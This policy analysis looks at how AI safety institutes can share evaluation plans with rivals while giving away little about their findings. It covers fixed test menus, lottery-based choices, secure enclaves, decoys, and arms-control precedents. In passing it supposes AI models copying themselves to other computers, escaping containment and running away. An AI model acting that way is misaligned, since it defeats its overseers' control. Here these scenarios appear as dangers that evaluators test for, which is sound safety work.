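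In the earlier chemistry example, institutes included chemistry in 90% of cases with the finding and 30% of cases without it. This likelihood ratio of 3 raised the probability of the finding from 10% to 25%. If all institutes instead include chemistry 90% of the time, whatever they have observed, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and the probability stays at 10%. A plan without chemistry also stops being a clue, because chemistry is missing from 10% of plans whether or not the institute has the finding.

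The new policy leads institutes to run unneeded tests. If one institute in ten has the finding, 36 of every 100 plans include chemistry under the old habits and 90 do under the new policy, so institutes run 54 extra sets of chemistry tests. Some of them might catch an unexpected danger, but each one takes specialists away from other work.

A menu that fixes only the domain names protects the part of a design that usually reveals the least, so the institute would also need to fix the number of tasks in each domain and the kind of person the tasks assume. Each added restriction would make it harder to respond to new dangers. The institute could run urgent tests privately, outside the shared plan, but it would have to keep its contracts and hiring from revealing them.

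The menu will eventually have to change, and people would ask what prompted an unscheduled change. It would help to have a rule that the institute revises the menu every second January, or to copy the menu from a public list such as the one in the Singapore Consensus.

### A wide ladder of difficulty

An evaluator can hide how capable it expected a system to be by spreading the tasks from very easy to very hard instead of clustering them around the expected level.

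Under the earlier model of task difficulty, an evaluator needs more tasks if it spreads them over a range of difficulty. With a = 1.5, suppose it can measure a system as precisely as it wants with 20 tasks that perfectly match the system's ability. For the same precision, it needs about 39 tasks if it spreads them evenly over five levels, from two units too easy to two units too hard, and about 68 if it spreads them evenly over nine levels, from four units too easy to four units too hard. The hardest tasks also tend to cost the most to write and check.

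If a ladder of tasks is centred on the expected ability, readers could still infer that ability from the midpoint. The evaluator should therefore choose the easiest and hardest tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on the expected ability, such as using tasks that take experts between half an hour and a month in every domain.

Testing across a wide range of difficulty has other benefits that offset some of the expense. It lets researchers track systems as they approach a dangerous level, which is why the 2023 guidance recommended it. An institute can also keep using the same ladder of tasks as systems improve, as long as the tasks don't end up in the systems' training data.

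### Choosing by lottery

If an evaluator can't fix a choice in advance, it could use a lottery weighted slightly towards the option it needs. Differential privacy uses known odds in the same way to limit what an attacker can learn.

Suppose the institute makes ten yes-or-no choices by separate lotteries, each with a likelihood ratio of at most exp(0.2), or about 1.22. The combined ratio can't exceed exp(0.2 × 10) = exp(2), or about 7.4. An observer who starts at a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 9, or about 45%.

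To keep each ratio that low, an institute that would answer yes with the finding and no without it can follow its own judgement only about 55% of the time, and the other 45% of its choices go against what it needs.

In return, the observer will usually learn much less than the cap allows. The probability reaches 45% only if all ten choices point towards the finding. Even when the finding is real, that happens about one time in 400, and on average only one more choice points towards the finding than away from it, which raises the probability from 10% to about 12%.

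The institute can publish the odds of its lottery without weakening the protection. But the cap covers only those ten choices, so a revealing job advertisement could still raise the probability above it. The staff must also accept the first draw, because redrawing until they like the result will reveal their preferences.

### Letting somebody else write the tests

Authors can't base a test on a finding they don't know about, so an institute could commission tests from a university group without telling it any results, or use an existing test.

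*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate for a shared method, AILuminate, a benchmark from the MLCommons consortium that tests whether models give harmful answers. Working groups from several organisations defined the hazards, and outside suppliers wrote the prompts under strict secrecy agreements. An institute that used the whole benchmark would reveal little beyond its choice of benchmark. But an off-the-shelf test may miss the narrow skill that worries the institute, and if the institute briefed its contractor about that skill, it would reveal its concern.

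Rivals could also write tests together, but the negotiations might reveal what each side has found. If one side insists on tasks in which models copy themselves to other computers and refuses to trade them away, the other will wonder what that side has seen. A neutral drafter could merge a list of topics from each side without saying who proposed what. But with only two sides, each could remove its own topics from the merged list and see what the other had asked for. To prevent this, the drafter would have to add its own topics or bring in more countries, which would slow the work down.

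Bucknall and colleagues add that a partner could insert backdoors into jointly built test systems. Verification software has a similar problem, and they suggest developing it openly and rewarding people who find flaws.

### Delay and uniform redaction

Evaluators can reveal less by waiting to share, because many findings become less sensitive with time. Thurnherr moves the results of pre-release tests from her most restricted category to the grey area once the system is released. An institute could likewise share each test plan a year after writing it.

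The delay should be the same for every plan, because an institute that holds back only the worrying ones reveals which ones they are. A year is also long enough for a plan to become outdated. At the recent growth rate in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, tasks designed for last year's systems would be about a sixth as long as today's systems need. Delay also defeats the purpose of sharing if a partner needs a warning now, and a year may be too short to protect a secret police source.

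Uniform redaction means removing the same kinds of detail from every plan, even where they aren't sensitive. The institute could leave out all task counts and give expert time only in broad bands, such as "one day to a week" instead of "two days". Suppose 70% of institutes with the finding and 50% of those without it have tasks in that band (invented figures). The likelihood ratio for task length then falls from 2.5 to 1.4, and the probability from all three choices falls from 62.5% to about 48%. Similarly, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, countries in the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights over their territory only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed beforehand.

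ISED Canada suggests sharing invented sample tasks instead of hazardous ones. Someone who hasn't seen the results should write the samples, which may otherwise contain the same clues as the originals.

Uniform redaction makes the plan less useful to an honest partner as well as to a spy. A partner who knows only that the tasks take between a day and a week can't judge whether they are any good, and getting that judgment was one of the main reasons for sharing them.

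### Running a test without showing it

An evaluator can also let someone use a test without reading it. The usual tool is a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the enclave uses a key derived from them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator both check this fingerprint against the program they agreed on before the developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

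In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an early trial in 2024 by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from the UK's AISI and Anthropic. They used harmless public stand-ins for the secrets, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, only 71 seconds of which they spent waiting for the computers. The trial left the model's architecture visible, which a developer with a secret model would probably not accept.

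In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Google DeepMind therefore had no transcripts from which to infer the evaluators' findings.

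The extra computing is small, at less than 5%. In their paper on this later test, Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code reviews now take more effort than the computing. The largest models would need many connected chips, which nobody has yet tried in this kind of test. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both developers and data owners.

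The parties still have to trust several companies. The enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer protects its keys and doesn't collude with the company running the computer. In the Gemini test, Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Google also used some proprietary code that the evaluators couldn't fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Rival states would find such compromises much harder to accept. A Chinese institute that used the same setup would have to trust three American companies, Google, Intel and Nvidia, with its secret questions.

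An enclave hides the questions, but the scores can still reveal how hard the test is. Suppose the institute lets a rival run the hidden biology test on the rival's own models and see the scores. The rival already knows roughly how capable those models are. If the weak ones fail, the middling ones pass half the tasks and the strong ones pass nearly all, the rival can estimate the test's difficulty. The institute could reveal less by limiting the number of runs or reporting only whether a model passed a threshold, but the rival would then also learn less about its own models.

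### Decoy tests

An evaluator might also try to mislead a rival with decoys. It could announce a large set of chemistry tests that it has no reason to run, or list tests that it never runs. A fixed menu also includes unnecessary tests, but it still works when everyone knows the policy, whereas a decoy works only while the rival believes it is real.

Decoys can also mislead allies. A smaller institute that copies the decoy chemistry tasks could waste months of its few chemists' time and give less attention to the danger that worried the evaluator. The rival might believe the decoys and speed up its own weapons research. The evaluator could then correct the rival's mistake only by admitting the deception.

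If the rival discovers one decoy, it has reason to doubt everything else the evaluator has shared. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator includes urgent containment tests in 50% of its plans if it has seen a model escape and in 5% if it hasn't. Seeing these tests in a plan then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and should raise a rival's estimate of the probability of an escape from 10% to about 53%. Now suppose the rival learns that half of all plans are decoys, and that 50% of decoys include these tests whether or not a model has escaped. The tests then appear in 27.5% of plans when there has been no escape, so the ratio falls to about 1.8 and the estimate rises only to about 17%. The decoys make the evaluator's true warnings much less convincing, which is a serious drawback if the two countries might one day have to contain a runaway system together.

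### What nuclear rivals shared

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), give two reasons why this was possible. Both countries would clearly benefit from preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

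The nearest equivalent in AI testing is probably general-purpose software for running evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues think tools such as the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot probably don't expose sensitive information, and the international network has already used both in a joint trial. Methods for keeping a model inside its test environment might also qualify, because both sides would benefit and an evaluator can often explain them without describing its own models. Sharing a very specific precaution would need more care, since it might reveal how an earlier model escaped.

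The device designs are a less useful guide to sharing test plans, because a good test plan often reflects what its writers have seen. The designs' value to the Soviet Union didn't depend on what had happened to American weapons.

The exchange of missile telemetry is a closer parallel because it involved real tests. Telemetry is the stream of measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to exchange recordings from all test flights of their long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles. They also agreed not to hide the data, with a few specified exceptions. Within 65 days of each flight, the country that ran the test had to explain how it encoded the measurements.

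The two countries wanted each other to have the results, rather than just a method, because START limited missile features that each side could check better with flight data. But they still had secrets to protect, and their rules used two of the safeguards that evaluators could adopt. Every flight had the same deadline, so a country that took the full 65 days gave no sign that it was worried about that flight in particular. The explanations also left out data broadcast from the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead, whether or not that data was sensitive on a given flight.

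The New START treaty of 2010 required much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* observes that the United States and Russia may have had more confidence in each other's intentions by then, though each still wanted to monitor the other's forces. None of the new limits depended on telemetry, and the countries agreed to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five each per year.

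A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that the United States and Russia had agreed to only one exchange of missile data for the year. It predicted that Russia would provide data from its ageing missiles instead of the new ones it was developing, and pointed out that the treaty let countries encrypt data from flights they didn't intend to share. The prediction is partisan, but the incentive it describes is real. An institute that could choose one test plan a year to give a rival would have the same incentive to pick an old one about a danger that no longer worried it. This would protect the institute's findings well, but the rival would learn very little about how the institute tests its newest systems.
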